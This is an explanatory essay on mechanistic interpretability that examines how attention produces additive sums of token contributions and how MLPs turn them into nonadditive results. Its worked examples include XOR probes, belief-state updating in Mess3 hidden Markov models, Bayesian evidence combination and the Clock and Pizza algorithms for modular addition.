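From the second layer on, the vector at a surname usually also contains information about the first name. This alone does not make the representation non-additive. If a first-layer head only copies the first name's vector with a fixed weight, the surname's vector is the sum of a first-name part and a surname part, and so is anything the next head copies from it. Elhage and colleagues call such a chain a "virtual attention head", because copying twice is equivalent to copying once with a different matrix.

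The first layer's MLP can introduce an interaction between tokens. Suppose it has a neuron that responds only to one particular full name. The neuron adds its output vector to the residual stream at the surname, and a head in the second layer copies this to later positions as part of the surname's value vector. The head's output is still a sum with one term per source position, but the surname's term now includes a component that is present only when that first name and surname occur together.

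Queries and keys in the second layer also depend on context, so a head there can attend strongly to a surname when a certain first name precedes it and weakly otherwise. In a first-layer head, one source token can affect another's weight only through the shared denominator, which reduces the weights of all the other tokens by the same proportion.

### Additivity without learning

In the favourable case, the attention weights are constants w₁ and w₂ and each value vector depends only on its own token. The head's output is then

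w₁ v(a) + w₂ v(b)

and its interaction term is exactly zero. This is a matter of arithmetic and holds whatever numbers W_V and W_O contain, including random ones. An untrained transformer usually comes close to this case, because its attention scores are small and its weights therefore nearly equal.

A small interaction share in the output of the first attention layer is thus weak evidence that the model has learned to represent combinations additively. A small share is informative when compared with the share in an untrained copy of the model, or when measured after several MLPs that could have introduced interactions.

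Linear probes need the same comparison. *Represented Is Not Computed* (2026) studies a transformer trained on an arithmetic task that has a closed-form solution. Probes recovered the intermediate quantities in this solution, such as B^D and N/B^D, almost perfectly, with R² values of 1.00 and 0.96 at the best layers. But probes could already decode such quantities substantially before the transformer was trained.

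### What an MLP can compute from a sum

Even if a vector is perfectly additive, the next layer need not treat its factors separately. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) starts from the fact that for two bits a and b, a single neuron computing ReLU(a + b − 1) gives a AND b. With one more neuron, an MLP can compute XOR as ReLU(a + b) − 2 ReLU(a + b − 1).

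| a | b | a + b | AND | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The input a + b has no interaction. The interaction share is one third for AND. It is 100% for XOR, because fixing either bit leaves the average of XOR at ½.

A theorem in *Deep Sets* (2017) implies that a network can in principle compute almost anything from a sum. If the possible elements are countable, every function f of a set X that does not depend on the order of the elements has the form

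f(X) = ρ(Σ φ(x))

for some functions φ and ρ, where the sum runs over the elements x of X. The proof numbers the elements 1, 2, 3 and so on, and lets φ map element n to 4⁻ⁿ. The set of elements 1 and 3 then has the sum 1/4 + 1/64 = 17/64, and no other set has the same sum. Since the sum identifies the set, ρ can simply look up the answer. The restriction to functions that ignore order also disappears if each element includes its position, as tokens with position embeddings do.

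A neural network may be unable to implement this construction. *On the Limitations of Representing Functions on Sets* (Wagstaff, Fuchs and colleagues, 2019) shows that φ sometimes has to be discontinuous at every point, whereas neural networks compute continuous functions. The paper therefore requires φ and ρ to be continuous. The sum then needs at least M dimensions to represent every continuous, order-independent function of M real numbers, and M dimensions are enough.

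The maximum of two numbers x and y can be computed from a sum of two-dimensional vectors. With φ(x) = (x, x²), the sum φ(x) + φ(y) has components S = x + y and Q = x² + y², and the larger number is (S + √(2Q − S²)) / 2. One dimension is too few if φ is continuous. If a sum determines the maximum of every set, one can find the largest element, subtract its φ from the sum, and repeat until the whole set is recovered. Different sets must therefore have different sums, but a continuous function cannot map M dimensions into fewer without sending two different inputs to the same point.

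This condition is not very restrictive for language models, which have discrete tokens and thousands of dimensions. More importantly, attention computes a weighted average, while *Deep Sets* uses a plain sum. Repeating a token makes a sum grow but leaves an average of identical vectors unchanged, which is why the result of Leemann and colleagues is compatible with the theorem.

Some trained transformers bring bits together first and combine them nonlinearly afterwards. *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (2026) describes models trained on a cellular automaton in which each new bit is the XOR of three neighbouring bits from the previous step. After the first layer, linear probes could partly recover the neighbouring bits but predicted the XOR only at chance level. After the second layer, they predicted the XOR with 98.4% accuracy. Since each layer contains both attention and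 an MLP, the probe results do not show which of the two computed the XOR.

### What addition cannot do without an MLP

Elhage and colleagues studied language models with one attention layer and no MLP. These models learn patterns that the researchers call skip-trigrams, in which an earlier token and the current token together make a particular next token more likely. For example, "mind" becomes more likely after "keep … in", and "bay" after "keep … at".

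A single head can learn both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" by attending to "keep" from "in" and from "at", and copying a vector that raises the scores of "mind" and "bay". But this also makes "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely. The contribution of "keep" to the score of "mind" minus the score of "bay" is the attention weight on "keep" times a number that doesn't depend on the current token. Since the weight is never negative, the head cannot use "keep" to favour "mind" after "in" and "bay" after "at". Elhage and colleagues frequently saw such errors in their models. An MLP neuron that responds to "keep" and "in" together could correct them, as could a second head that attends to "keep" only from "at".

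If the attention weights are constant, extra heads don't help with a task such as XOR. All the heads together still compute a linear function of the bits, and no threshold on a linear function gives XOR. With softmax, extra heads can help, as in the two-head example above, but one head without an MLP still cannot compute XOR. Its output has the form N/D, where N and D are linear in the bits and D is positive. This output exceeds a threshold t exactly when N − tD is positive, and N − tD is also linear.

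Rajaraman and colleagues extend this to parity, which is 1 if an odd number of bits are 1. They prove that k heads can compute the parity of k bits but not of k + 1, however wide the vectors and however precise the numbers. When the k heads are put over a common denominator, each term in the numerator is a product of k factors that each depend on at most one bit, so no term can depend on all k + 1 bits. They then sum the numerator over all inputs, adding it where the parity is even and subtracting it where the parity is odd. For each term, flipping a bit it does not depend on changes only its sign, so the sum is zero. If the heads computed parity, the numerator's signed values would all have the same sign and could not sum to zero. Viswanathan and colleagues reached the same head count with a different argument, which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol found and the proof checker Lean has verified.

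For almost all functions of n bits, the required number of heads grows nearly as fast as 2ⁿ. An MLP does better on parity, needing only n ReLU neurons for n bits if it is given the number of ones. These neurons continue the pattern of the XOR formula. But Rajaraman and colleagues cite a proof that no fixed one-layer transformer, even with an MLP, can compute parity for inputs of every length.

Attention also differs from additive matrix binding, Ax + By. Wattenberg and Viégas note that each head's matrix has low rank, that different heads may overlap, and that transformers include nonlinearities (activation functions and layer normalisation). Overlap matters because if two heads have similar matrices A and B, Ax + By is close to A(x + y), and the roles of x and y become hard to tell apart.

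A single head applies the same matrix to every source token. If its weights are constant and equal and it has no information about position, its output loses word order, as the plain sum x + y does. To separate roles, a model needs different heads for different roles, or token vectors that already contain the token's position or role.

### XORs that linear probes can read

In an additive representation of two bits a and b, every linear readout has the form α(a) + β(b). Its values for (0, 0) and (1, 1) therefore have the same sum as its values for (0, 1) and (1, 0), so the first two cannot both be below a threshold while the other two are above it. If a linear probe decodes XOR perfectly, the representation must contain an interaction between the bits.

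Marks (2024), in *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, found that such probes work in Llama-2-13B, a language model from Meta, after setting out to show they would not. The test data were statements about the locations of cities, together with their negations. Marks put "Alice:" before half of them and "Bob:" before the other half, and took the residual stream at the final full stop in layer 14. A linear probe could tell almost perfectly whether a statement contained exactly one of "Alice:" and "not". This feature has no obvious use to the model. Other pairs of features gave similar results.

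But the interaction was small. Marks ranked directions by how much the vectors vary along them. The presence of "not" corresponded to the first direction and "Alice" to the third, while the XOR became visible only from the sixth onwards. A commenter reported a weaker result from a similar test on another model. Probes for the separate features were over 90% accurate, but probes for the XOR reached at most 75%. A linear probe could reach 75% even with an additive representation if the four combinations of features are equally common and form tight clusters, because it can classify three of the four correctly.

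Marks thought the most likely explanation was that the model computes many useful features correlated with "a and b", from which a probe can piece together the XOR of a and b. The model might also compute many combinations early on in case they are useful later. Marks tested a copy of the model with shuffled weights and concluded that the XOR direction was not just a chance result of applying many nonlinear steps to the two features. A commenter added that two features carried by the same head compete for its attention, so the vector for one changes systematically when the other is present. Softmax produces this interaction in the two-by-two example.

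Later work has made an accidental origin more plausible. Hänni and colleagues study superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions by using nearly orthogonal directions. They construct an MLP that computes the AND of every pair of features with far fewer neurons than there are pairs, provided few features are active at once. Each neuron takes a random subset of the features as input and fires if at least two of them are active. Averaging the outputs of the neurons whose subsets contain two particular features approximates the AND of those features. Other active features cause errors, but these are mostly small because few features are active.

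Hänni and colleagues also prove that a sufficiently wide MLP with random weights already makes all these ANDs linearly readable. If a, b and a AND b are linearly readable, so is a XOR b, which equals a + b − 2(a AND b). They suggest that this could explain Marks's finding, and warn that a probe may detect features that the model never uses. The theorem shows that XOR can become readable by accident in wide layers with sparse inputs, but not that this happened in Llama-2-13B, and Marks's test with shuffled weights is evidence against it.

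Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained small networks to compute the AND of every pair of inputs. The main setting had 100 inputs, three of them active at a time, and 1,000 ReLU neurons for 4,950 pairs. Every neuron responded to every input, unlike in the sparse construction of Hänni and colleagues, and each response used one of only two weights, typically about 0.1 or −0.25. For any two inputs, the neurons fall into four groups according to their pair of weights, and suitable combinations of the four group averages give AND, XOR or any other function of the two bits. Other active inputs add noise, but averaging over many neurons reduces it. When ten or more inputs were active at once, some networks learned only a purely additive approximation to AND, about 0.4 times the sum of the two inputs.

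This circuit may also resolve a puzzle that Marks raised. If a probe for a is trained only on data in which b is 0, then a and a XOR b are identical, and the probe could learn either. Such probes should therefore often fail when b becomes 1, but many keep working. For example, a probe trained to recognise true statements from Alice also worked on Bob's, although transfer from plain to negated statements was less reliable. In the circuit that Newgas found, reading a XOR b takes considerably larger weights than reading a. Probe training usually penalises large weights, so a probe will tend to learn a.

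### What the sum still determines

The argument from resemblance is right that the sum matters to the next MLP. If two combinations of value vectors give the same sum, and the vector already at the current position is the same, any MLP will produce the same output for both.

An additive input also limits which combinations a single neuron can distinguish. Ignoring normalisation, the input to the neuron's nonlinearity has the form α(a) + β(b). Suppose this input is positive for "red square" and "blue circle". The inputs for "red circle" and "blue square" add up to the same total as those two, so at least one of them must also be positive. A ReLU neuron that is active for the first two combinations is therefore active for at least one of the others, and the model needs more than one neuron to separate the two pairs. A similar limitation causes the skip-trigram errors.

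When the input is additive, a researcher who knows α and β for every neuron can calculate the MLP's output for any combination, including those absent from the training data. The output need not be additive, because trained MLPs often add interactions to additive inputs. In a transformer that predicts a hidden state, the MLP reshapes the sum from attention.

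## Predicting a hidden state: attention adds evidence and the MLP reshapes it

In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (2025), Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues trained small transformers on random sequences for which the best possible prediction has an exact formula. They could therefore calculate what the vectors would be if attention simply added one contribution per token, and what they would be if the model combined the tokens correctly. The actual vectors closely matched the sum just after attention and closely matched the correct combination after the MLP.

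### Hidden Markov models and belief states

A hidden Markov model generates tokens from a process whose state is hidden. At each step, the process stays in its current state or moves to a new one, with probabilities that depend only on the current state, and emits a token. The transformer receives only the tokens.

Piotrowski and colleagues used a family of these models called Mess3. It has three hidden states, A, B and C, and three matching tokens, a, b and c. Two numbers define each member of the family:

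- x is the probability of moving to each of the other two states, so the process stays in its current state with probability 1 − 2x.
- α is the probability that the state it arrives in emits the matching token. Each of the other two tokens has probability (1 − α)/2.

The belief state is the probability distribution over hidden states that an ideal predictor holds after seeing the tokens so far. In Mess3 it consists of three probabilities that sum to one, so it corresponds to a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty that the hidden state is A, B or C. The centre is the stationary distribution π = (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), the share of time the process spends in each state in the long run. It is also the correct belief before any token has arrived.

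The belief states after all possible sequences form a fractal pattern in the triangle. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) used linear regression to recover this pattern from the last layer of a four-layer transformer trained on Mess3 with x = 0.05 and α = 0.85. Their result didn't show how a transformer produces this pattern.

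### Why exact updating is recursive

An ideal predictor updates its belief in two steps for every new token.

1. Prediction: the hidden state may have changed, so a probability p for any state becomes x + (1 − 3x)p.
2. Evidence: it multiplies each probability by the chance that this state emits the observed token, then divides by the total so that the probabilities again sum to one.

One setting in the experiments is x = 0.15 and α = 0.6. If the first token is a, the probability of A rises from 1/3 to 0.6. If the second token is also a, the prediction step lowers the probability of A to 0.48 and raises B and C from 0.2 to 0.26 each. Multiplying these by 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 gives 0.288, 0.052 and 0.052, and dividing by their total of 0.392 gives a probability of 0.735 for A.

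The evidence step added 0.267 the first time and 0.255 the second, but after a long run of a's it adds only 0.218. A token's effect depends on the belief produced by the earlier tokens, so the obvious way to compute it is one token at a time. An attention layer instead processes all positions in parallel. In a one-layer transformer, each value vector depends only on the source token and its position, so it cannot reflect the current belief.

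### One correction per token

Piotrowski and colleagues asked what the update becomes when it may only add up contributions from individual tokens. Their constrained update starts from π. For each past token, it adds the change which that token would make to the probabilities for the current state if it were the only token observed:

constrained belief = π + Σₙ [P(current state | token n places back) − π]

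In Mess3 the corrections have a simple form. A current token a on its own gives the belief (α, (1 − α)/2, (1 − α)/2). Subtracting π gives its correction, which for α = 0.6 is (0.267, −0.133, −0.133). If the token lies further back, the process has had time to move on. Each prediction step leaves a probability of 1/3 unchanged and multiplies any distance from 1/3 by 1 − 3x. Writing c(z) for the correction of a current token z, we get

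constrained belief = π + Σₙ (1 − 3x)ⁿ c(token n places back)

The factor 1 − 3x is an eigenvalue of the matrix of transition probabilities, which means that the matrix only rescales certain vectors by this number. In Mess3 these are all the vectors whose entries sum to zero, including every correction. (This version of the formula follows the paper's appendix. The main text normalises the corrections slightly differently, which in Mess3 changes their length but not their direction.)

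For x = 0.15 and α = 0.6, the probability of state A develops as follows.

| Tokens | Constrained update | Exact update |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| a a | 0.747 | 0.735 |
| a a a | 0.827 | 0.788 |
| a long run of a's | 0.926 | 0.818 |

The constrained update overshoots because the newest a adds 0.267 no matter how probable A already is. The error grows quickly with stronger evidence and a more persistent state. At x = 0.05 and α = 0.85, two a's give 1.29 instead of 0.97. A probability can't be 1.29, so this point lies outside the triangle, but a residual stream can still contain it.

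### How attention produces the sum

The constrained update has the same form as the output of an attention head. Matching the two term by term predicts how the head should behave. The attention weight on a source should be multiplied by 1 − 3x with each further step of distance, whatever the tokens are. The value vectors should point in only three directions, one for each token, from the centre of a triangle towards its corners.

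The transformers had one layer, 64 numbers in each residual vector, 256 MLP neurons and one or two heads. Piotrowski and colleagues trained a separate model for each pair of α and x, on about 15 million tokens, and recorded its vectors for every possible sequence of up to ten tokens. At x = 0.15 and α = 0.6, the value vectors did form three clusters at the corners of a triangle. The attention weights hardly depended on which tokens were present. They decayed approximately as 0.55ⁿ for a token n places back, so a token three places back contributed about a sixth of the undecayed correction.

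Softmax forces attention weights to sum to one, but the factors (1 − 3x)ⁿ do not. However, the theory fixes only the product of the weight and the value vector, so a larger weight can go with a shorter vector. This happened at the second position, which can attend only to itself and the first token. It gave the first token an unusually large weight, and that token's value vector was correspondingly short. The current token's correction comes partly from its embedding and partly from the head attending to the current position. At the first two positions, the embeddings lay along the predicted line but pointed in the direction opposite to the prediction, and the researchers do not know why.

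The attention weights depend on distance and hardly at all on the tokens, so the softmax denominator creates almost no interaction between tokens. The vector after attention is therefore close to additive, with the token at each position as one factor. Constant weights would make it additive even without training. Training made the weights decay at a rate that matches the hidden process and made the value vectors match the corrections.

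### Why a negative eigenvalue needs a second head

When x is greater than 1/3, the factor 1 − 3x is negative. At x = 0.5, the process leaves its current state at every step, so a token that suggests state A now is evidence against A one step later and weak evidence for A two steps later. The token's correction is multiplied by 1 at the current step, −0.5 one step later, 0.25 after two steps, −0.125 after three, and so on.

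A single head cannot produce these alternating signs because its attention weights are never negative and it sends the same value vector from a given source to every later position. Two heads can produce them if their value vectors point in opposite directions, with one head attending to sources at even distances and the other to sources at odd distances. The trained two-head models worked this way. A one-head model trained at x = 0.5 predicted less well, and its vectors did not reproduce the pattern of belief states. Adding a second head fixed both problems, and one layer with two heads was sufficient at all the settings tested.

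### The geometry before and after the MLP

Piotrowski and colleagues examined the geometry of the vectors using principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. The vectors formed fractal patterns both before and after the MLP. The pattern before the MLP resembled the one from the constrained update and often looked quite different from the true belief states, while the pattern after it resembled the true belief states. The MLP had stretched some regions and compressed others while keeping distinct regions apart. In models with more layers, they found that later layers refine the representation further.

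The constrained update closely matches the vectors after attention when α is between 0.2 and 0.6. Outside this range the deviations grow gradually, but the overall shape stays similar. Simplex, the research group behind the work, calls the fit good but not perfect. At α = 1/3 every state emits all three tokens equally often, so the range includes cases where a single token is fairly weak evidence. Weak evidence makes the exact update nearly additive, which may be why the constrained update fits best there, but Piotrowski and colleagues leave the question open.

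They also describe what the MLP does to the pattern without explaining how its neurons do it. One possible method follows from a lemma in *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (Dai, Gao and colleagues, 2026). The exact next-token probabilities are a linear function of features that each represent one complete combination of recent tokens, and a ReLU neuron can compute such a feature by firing only if every token matches. This would take one neuron per combination, but ten tokens of three kinds have 59,049 combinations and the MLP has 256 neurons, so it must use a more compact method. The triangle also doesn't account for everything in the vectors. At x = 0.15 and α = 0.6, no two dimensions capture more than 89% of the variance after attention or 77% after the MLP.

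The match with the true belief states may remain approximate however long training lasts. In *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling*, Farrugia-Roberts (2026) trained four-layer transformers on Mess3 and measured how well a linear probe recovered the belief states. The error fell steadily for tens of millions of training steps. In the one model trained for 100 million steps, it then rose and began to level off, as if the vectors were settling near the Bayesian pattern but not on it. Predictions can still be very accurate. In *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025), a 2.68-million-parameter transformer learned another hidden Markov task, and the entropy of its predictions differed from the exact value by only 0.000075 bits on average at sequence lengths seen in training.

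Another reason for caution about Mess3 is that its belief states and next-token probabilities are linear functions of each other, so a linear probe cannot show which of them a model represents. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) point this out in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, and their own experiments included processes without this property. They gave six pretrained language models long sequences from 40 hidden Markov models. Linear probes recovered the belief states with peak R² values between 0.83 and 0.99, and for two of the four families of processes they were more accurate than the next-token probabilities would allow. Changing the belief part of the vectors also moved the models' predictions towards the new belief. These results make it more likely that transformers track hidden states in general, but they don't show whether pretrained models also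 begin with a sum of separate corrections.

### Two observations of a fixed state

A simpler case isolates the step that addition gets wrong. Suppose a hidden variable has two possible values, yes and no, and never changes. The prior probability of yes is 0.5. Two independent observations each point to the correct value 80% of the time, and both point to yes. Either one alone would raise the probability from 0.5 to 0.8, a correction of 0.3. Adding both corrections gives

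0.5 + 0.3 + 0.3 = 1.1

Bayes' rule multiplies instead. The weight for yes is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.32, and the weight for no is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.02. The probability of yes is therefore 0.32/0.34 = 16/17, or about 0.94.

The log-odds of yes are ln(P(yes)/P(no)). They start at 0, and each observation multiplies the odds by 4, which adds ln 4 ≈ 1.39 to the log-odds.

| Observations pointing to yes | Probability | Log-odds |
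|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5 | 0 |
| Only the first | 0.8 | 1.39 |
| Only the second | 0.8 | 1.39 |
| Both | 0.94 | 2.77 |

When the factors are whether each observation is present, the log-odds are exactly additive, while the probabilities have an interaction share of about 6%. Both columns describe the same beliefs, so whether a combination is additive depends on the coordinates. It also depends on which combinations one compares. If an observation of yes is compared with an observation of no, instead of with a missing observation, the four probabilities are 16/17, 1/2, 1/2 and 1/17. These happen to be additive, because the first and last sum to one, as do the middle two. With three observations, the probabilities are no longer additive. As the number of yes observations goes from zero to three, the probability rises by 0.18, then 0.60, then 0.18.

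In general, the log-probability of a hypothesis equals its log prior, plus one term for each observation, minus a normalising term (*Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention*, 2026). The normalising term depends on all the observations together, so the log-probabilities are not additive. But it is the same for every hypothesis, so it cancels in the log-odds, which are therefore additive. In other problems, evidence adds in other coordinates. When the hidden quantity is a number and the noise is Gaussian, these are the precision (one divided by the variance) and the mean multiplied by the precision (*Kalman Linear Attention*, 2026).

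Mess3 is not additive in log-odds because its hidden state changes. The evidence step is a sum in log-odds, but the prediction step is linear in the probabilities, and neither set of coordinates makes both steps additive. A sum of log-odds can still be a good approximation. A language model's output scores are log-probabilities up to a shared constant, so adding one contribution per token to the scores adds evidence in log-odds for the next token. Dai and colleagues trained a one-layer, one-head transformer on a different three-state process and found that the model's readout of the vectors after attention nearly matched the best predictor that adds a separate contribution from each of the last eight tokens.

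Adding evidence also fails, in any coordinates, when each observation is uninformative on its own. If the hidden variable is the XOR of two random bits, the correction from each bit is zero, even though the two bits together determine the variable.

### From the sum to the correct belief

The sum of 1.1 is not a valid probability, but it still determines the correct one. Let k be the number of observations pointing to yes minus the number pointing to no. The sum is 0.5 + 0.3k, and the exact probability is 4ᵏ/(1 + 4ᵏ). An MLP that receives the sum therefore only needs to apply an S-shaped function that leaves 0.5 and 0.8 unchanged and maps 1.1 to 0.94 and 1.4 to 0.985. In Mess3, the MLP performs a more complicated version of this in two dimensions. Attention produces an additive sum, which the MLP converts into a belief that is not additive in the same coordinates.

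This requires the sum to grow when observations agree. The average of identical value vectors is the same no matter how many there are, so a model whose head averages the observations must get their count from somewhere else.

Mohammadpour and Franke (2026), in *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes*, found a model that solves this problem with normalisation. Their sequences consist of groups of three tokens. One token stands for a cause with two equally likely values, and the other two stand for effects that each agree with the cause with probability 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9, depending on the group's alphabet. The tokens appear in random order. When both effects come before the cause and the reliability is 0.8, predicting the cause is the two-observation problem above.

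Mohammadpour and Franke trained 45 two-layer transformers with 4,051 parameters each. In every one, a single attention layer combined information from the tokens, using weights that depended only on position. They fitted the vectors after this layer with a constant plus one term for each of two tokens, and the remaining interaction was negligible. Each token contributed a little over half of what it would contribute alone, so the result was roughly an average. Along the direction that represents the belief about the cause, two agreeing effects looked the same as one, and two conflicting effects cancelled out.

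The final layer normalisation supplied most of the missing increase. Besides its value, each token's vector contains a part for its role (cause, first effect or second effect). These three parts sum to zero, so the average of any two is minus half the third, which makes the vector shorter after two tokens than after one. Normalisation therefore divides by a smaller σ, which enlarges the part that represents the belief. After two effects, the log-odds of the cause rose towards twice their value after one, as Bayes' rule requires.

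For one alphabet in each model, Mohammadpour and Franke had removed from training every case in which the model predicts the cause after both effects. The log-odds also rose for that alphabet but fell short of doubling, because the vector shrank only 67% as much as it did for the other alphabets. They also shifted vectors along the belief direction. When the model had seen only one effect, the shift changed its predictions for both the cause and the other effect, in close to the proportion given by Bayes' rule.

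## Modular addition: how an MLP computes with an averaged pair of numbers

The sum a + b modulo p is the remainder after dividing a + b by p, so 10 + 3 modulo 12 is 1, as on a clock. In the hidden-state models, the sum from attention already approximated the answer. Small transformers that learn modular addition often add two vectors whose sum points in a different direction from the answer, so the MLP has to compute the answer from that sum.

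### Numbers on a circle

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) trained one-layer transformers on addition modulo 113. The model received a, b and an equals sign, and predicted the answer at the equals sign. The main model had four heads, 512 ReLU neurons and no layer normalisation, and it trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon memorised these pairs, but its accuracy on the rest stayed low until about 10,000 passes through the training data, then rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed generalisation grokking.

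The trained embeddings placed the numbers around circles. On one circle, the number t has the vector

Eₜ = (cos wt, sin wt), with w = 2πk/p

where the frequency k is a whole number that sets the step from one number to the next. The model used five frequencies. For each candidate answer c, its score was close to a weighted sum of cos(w(a + b − c)) over these five, which explained 95% of the variance in the scores. Every one of these cosines is largest at the right answer, while at wrong answers they tend to cancel. When Nanda and colleagues removed the five frequencies, performance fell to chance. Removing all the others slightly improved it.

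### Clock and Pizza

One way to get from the two embeddings to a + b is the identity

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

and a similar one for the sine. Both multiply numbers from one embedding by numbers from the other, which a sum with fixed weights cannot do. Attention can, because its weights depend on the tokens. If the weight on b's value vector varies with cos(wa), the head's output contains cos(wa) times that vector. Nanda and colleagues concluded that their attention and MLP layers computed the products between them.

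Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, named this method Clock and described another, which they named Pizza. They worked with p = 59 and compared an ordinary one-layer transformer with one whose attention weights were constant. Constant attention can only average the two embeddings:

(E_a + E_b)/2 = cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

The direction of this vector depends on a + b and its length on a − b. The MLP doubles the angle, and the final matrix compares the result with the vector of each candidate answer.

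| | Clock | Pizza |
|---|---|---|
| What attention supplies | Products of the two embeddings | Their average |
| Nonlinear operation needed | Multiplication | Absolute value |
| Score for answer c | cos(w(a + b − c)) | \|cos(w(a − b)/2)\| × cos(w(a + b − c)) |

### A worked example on a 12-hour dial

On a clock face of radius 1, each hour is 30° further clockwise from 12. If a point's coordinates are its height above the centre and its distance to the right, the vector for 2 is (0.5, 0.87) and the vector for 4 is (−0.5, 0.87). Their sum is (0, 1.73), which has length 1.73 and points at 3, half the answer of 6.

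The other pairs that add up to 6 on the dial give the following sums. (The average that attention computes is half as long and points the same way.)

| Pair | Sum of vectors | Length | Points at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 3 | (0, 2) | 2 | 3 |
| 2 and 4 | (0, 1.73) | 1.73 | 3 |
| 1 and 5 | (0, 1) | 1 | 3 |
| 12 and 6 | (0, 0) | 0 | Nothing |
| 11 and 7 | (0, −1) | 1 | 9 |
| 10 and 8 | (0, −1.73) | 1.73 | 9 |
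| 9 and 9 | (0, −2) | 2 | 9 |

All these sums lie on one line through the centre. Some point at 3, which is half of an ordinary total of 6, and others point at 9, which is half of 18. Doubling the angle removes this difference, because 90° becomes 180° and 270° becomes 540°, which is also 180°, the position of 6. Each answer therefore has its own line through the centre. The points nearest to that line form two opposite slices of the disc, which is where the name Pizza comes from.

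The length of the averaged vector carries no information about the answer, but it still affects the MLP's output. In the Pizza formula, the length scales every candidate's score equally. The right answer still has the highest score, but its margin over neighbouring candidates is smaller when the inputs are 1 and 5 than when they are 2 and 4.

### How ReLU neurons double an angle

Twelve ReLU neurons without biases are enough to add hours on the dial. Neuron h takes the dot product of the sum of the two hours' unit vectors with the unit vector for hour h, sets negative values to zero, and outputs the unit vector for hour 2h scaled by the result. For 2 and 4, the neuron for hour 3 has activation 1.73 and its output points at 6. The neurons for 2 and 4 have activation 1.5 and their outputs point at 4 and 8, while those for 1 and 5 have activation 0.87 and their outputs point at 2 and 10. The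 outputs add up to a vector of length 2.37 that points at 6, because their parts perpendicular to that direction cancel. For 8 and 10, the neurons for 7 to 11 are active instead and produce the same vector.

*Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) found this arrangement in transformers with constant attention. In the main model, most of the 512 neurons responded almost entirely to one frequency, and the angle at which a neuron wrote was twice the angle at which it read. If infinitely many neurons covered all angles evenly, their total would be an integral exactly proportional to cos(w(a + b − c)), apart from the factor for length. The trained neurons approximated this integral with an error of 3% to 5%. Of 151 models trained from different random starts, 100 read and wrote at matching frequencies in every neuron, and in 78 of those the doubled angles fitted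 well at every frequency.

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, tested which property of ReLU matters. They trained a network without attention to add modulo p = 23. It passes the sum of two embeddings to 512 neurons without biases. After training the network with ReLU, they replaced ReLU with other functions without retraining. Accuracy stayed at 100% with the absolute value, the square and the fourth power. It fell to about 4%, which is chance for 23 possible answers, with the cube or with no nonlinearity.

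The reason is visible on the dial, where the sum for 8 and 10 is exactly the negative of the sum for 2 and 4, even though both pairs have the answer 6. The cube and the identity turn a negated input into a negated output, so they would give the two pairs opposite scores. A function that has the same output for z and −z gives them the same scores. ReLU works because it is half of z plus half of |z|, and the |z| part is the same for both pairs.

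### Opposite numbers

Pizza fails when the two numbers lie opposite each other. On the dial, 1 + 7 is 8, 2 + 8 is 10 and 3 + 9 is 12, but in each case the two numbers' vectors add to zero, so the MLP must produce the same output for all three. When p is odd, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but nearly opposite numbers still give a short vector and a small margin.

Using several circles helps because numbers that are nearly opposite at one frequency usually aren't at another. Zhong and colleagues kept only some of the circles in the embeddings of their constant-attention model. The model answered 32.8% of pairs correctly with one circle and 91.4% with the three main ones.

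The model also had three weaker circles, each with twice the step of a main circle. On a dial with steps of 60° instead of 30°, 1 and 7 are both at 60°, so their average has full length. The opposite direction is 240°, the position of their sum, 8, on the original dial. This works for every opposite pair. With all six circles, the model was right every time.

An identity makes clear what the extra circles correct. With squared neurons, which He and colleagues use for their theory, the length factor is squared as well, and the score for c splits into three terms:

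cos²(w(a − b)/2) cos(w(a + b − c)) = ½ cos(w(a + b − c)) + ¼ cos(w(2a − c)) + ¼ cos(w(2b − c))

Only the term with a + b is useful, because the other two favour the wrong answers 2a and 2b. He et al. prove that when a network uses all frequencies equally, its scores have a main peak at a + b and false peaks half as high at 2a and 2b. For a = 2 and b = 4, the false peaks are at 4 and 8. The 2a and 2b terms each depend on only one of the numbers, so a model can cancel them with a weighted sum of double-step embeddings, which the reversed second circle provides.

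This correction explains an odd result from Yip and colleagues. The scores of their main constant-attention model fitted the Clock formula (R² = 0.98) better than the Pizza formula (R² = 0.86). When they counted only the absolute-value half of ReLU, Pizza fitted better (0.99, against 0.85 for Clock). They attribute the difference to the double-step frequencies.

The identity also gives the additive decomposition when the factors are a and b. The MLP's input is the sum of two embeddings, so its interaction share is zero. In the output of squared neurons, the terms with 2a and 2b are the separate factor vectors, and the term with a + b is the interaction, which accounts for two thirds of the variance. If the model cancels the false terms completely, the interaction share is 100%, because for any fixed a the right answers are spread evenly around the circle as b varies, so their vectors average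 to zero.

### Tests that distinguish Clock from Pizza

Zhong and colleagues proposed two measures for classifying trained networks automatically.

**Gradient symmetricity** measures how similarly a candidate's score responds to small changes in E_a and in E_b. It is the cosine similarity between the score's gradients with respect to the two embeddings, averaged over many combinations of a, b and c. If the score depends only on E_a + E_b, the gradients are identical. In the Clock formula, the gradient for one embedding contains the other embedding, so the two gradients generally differ.

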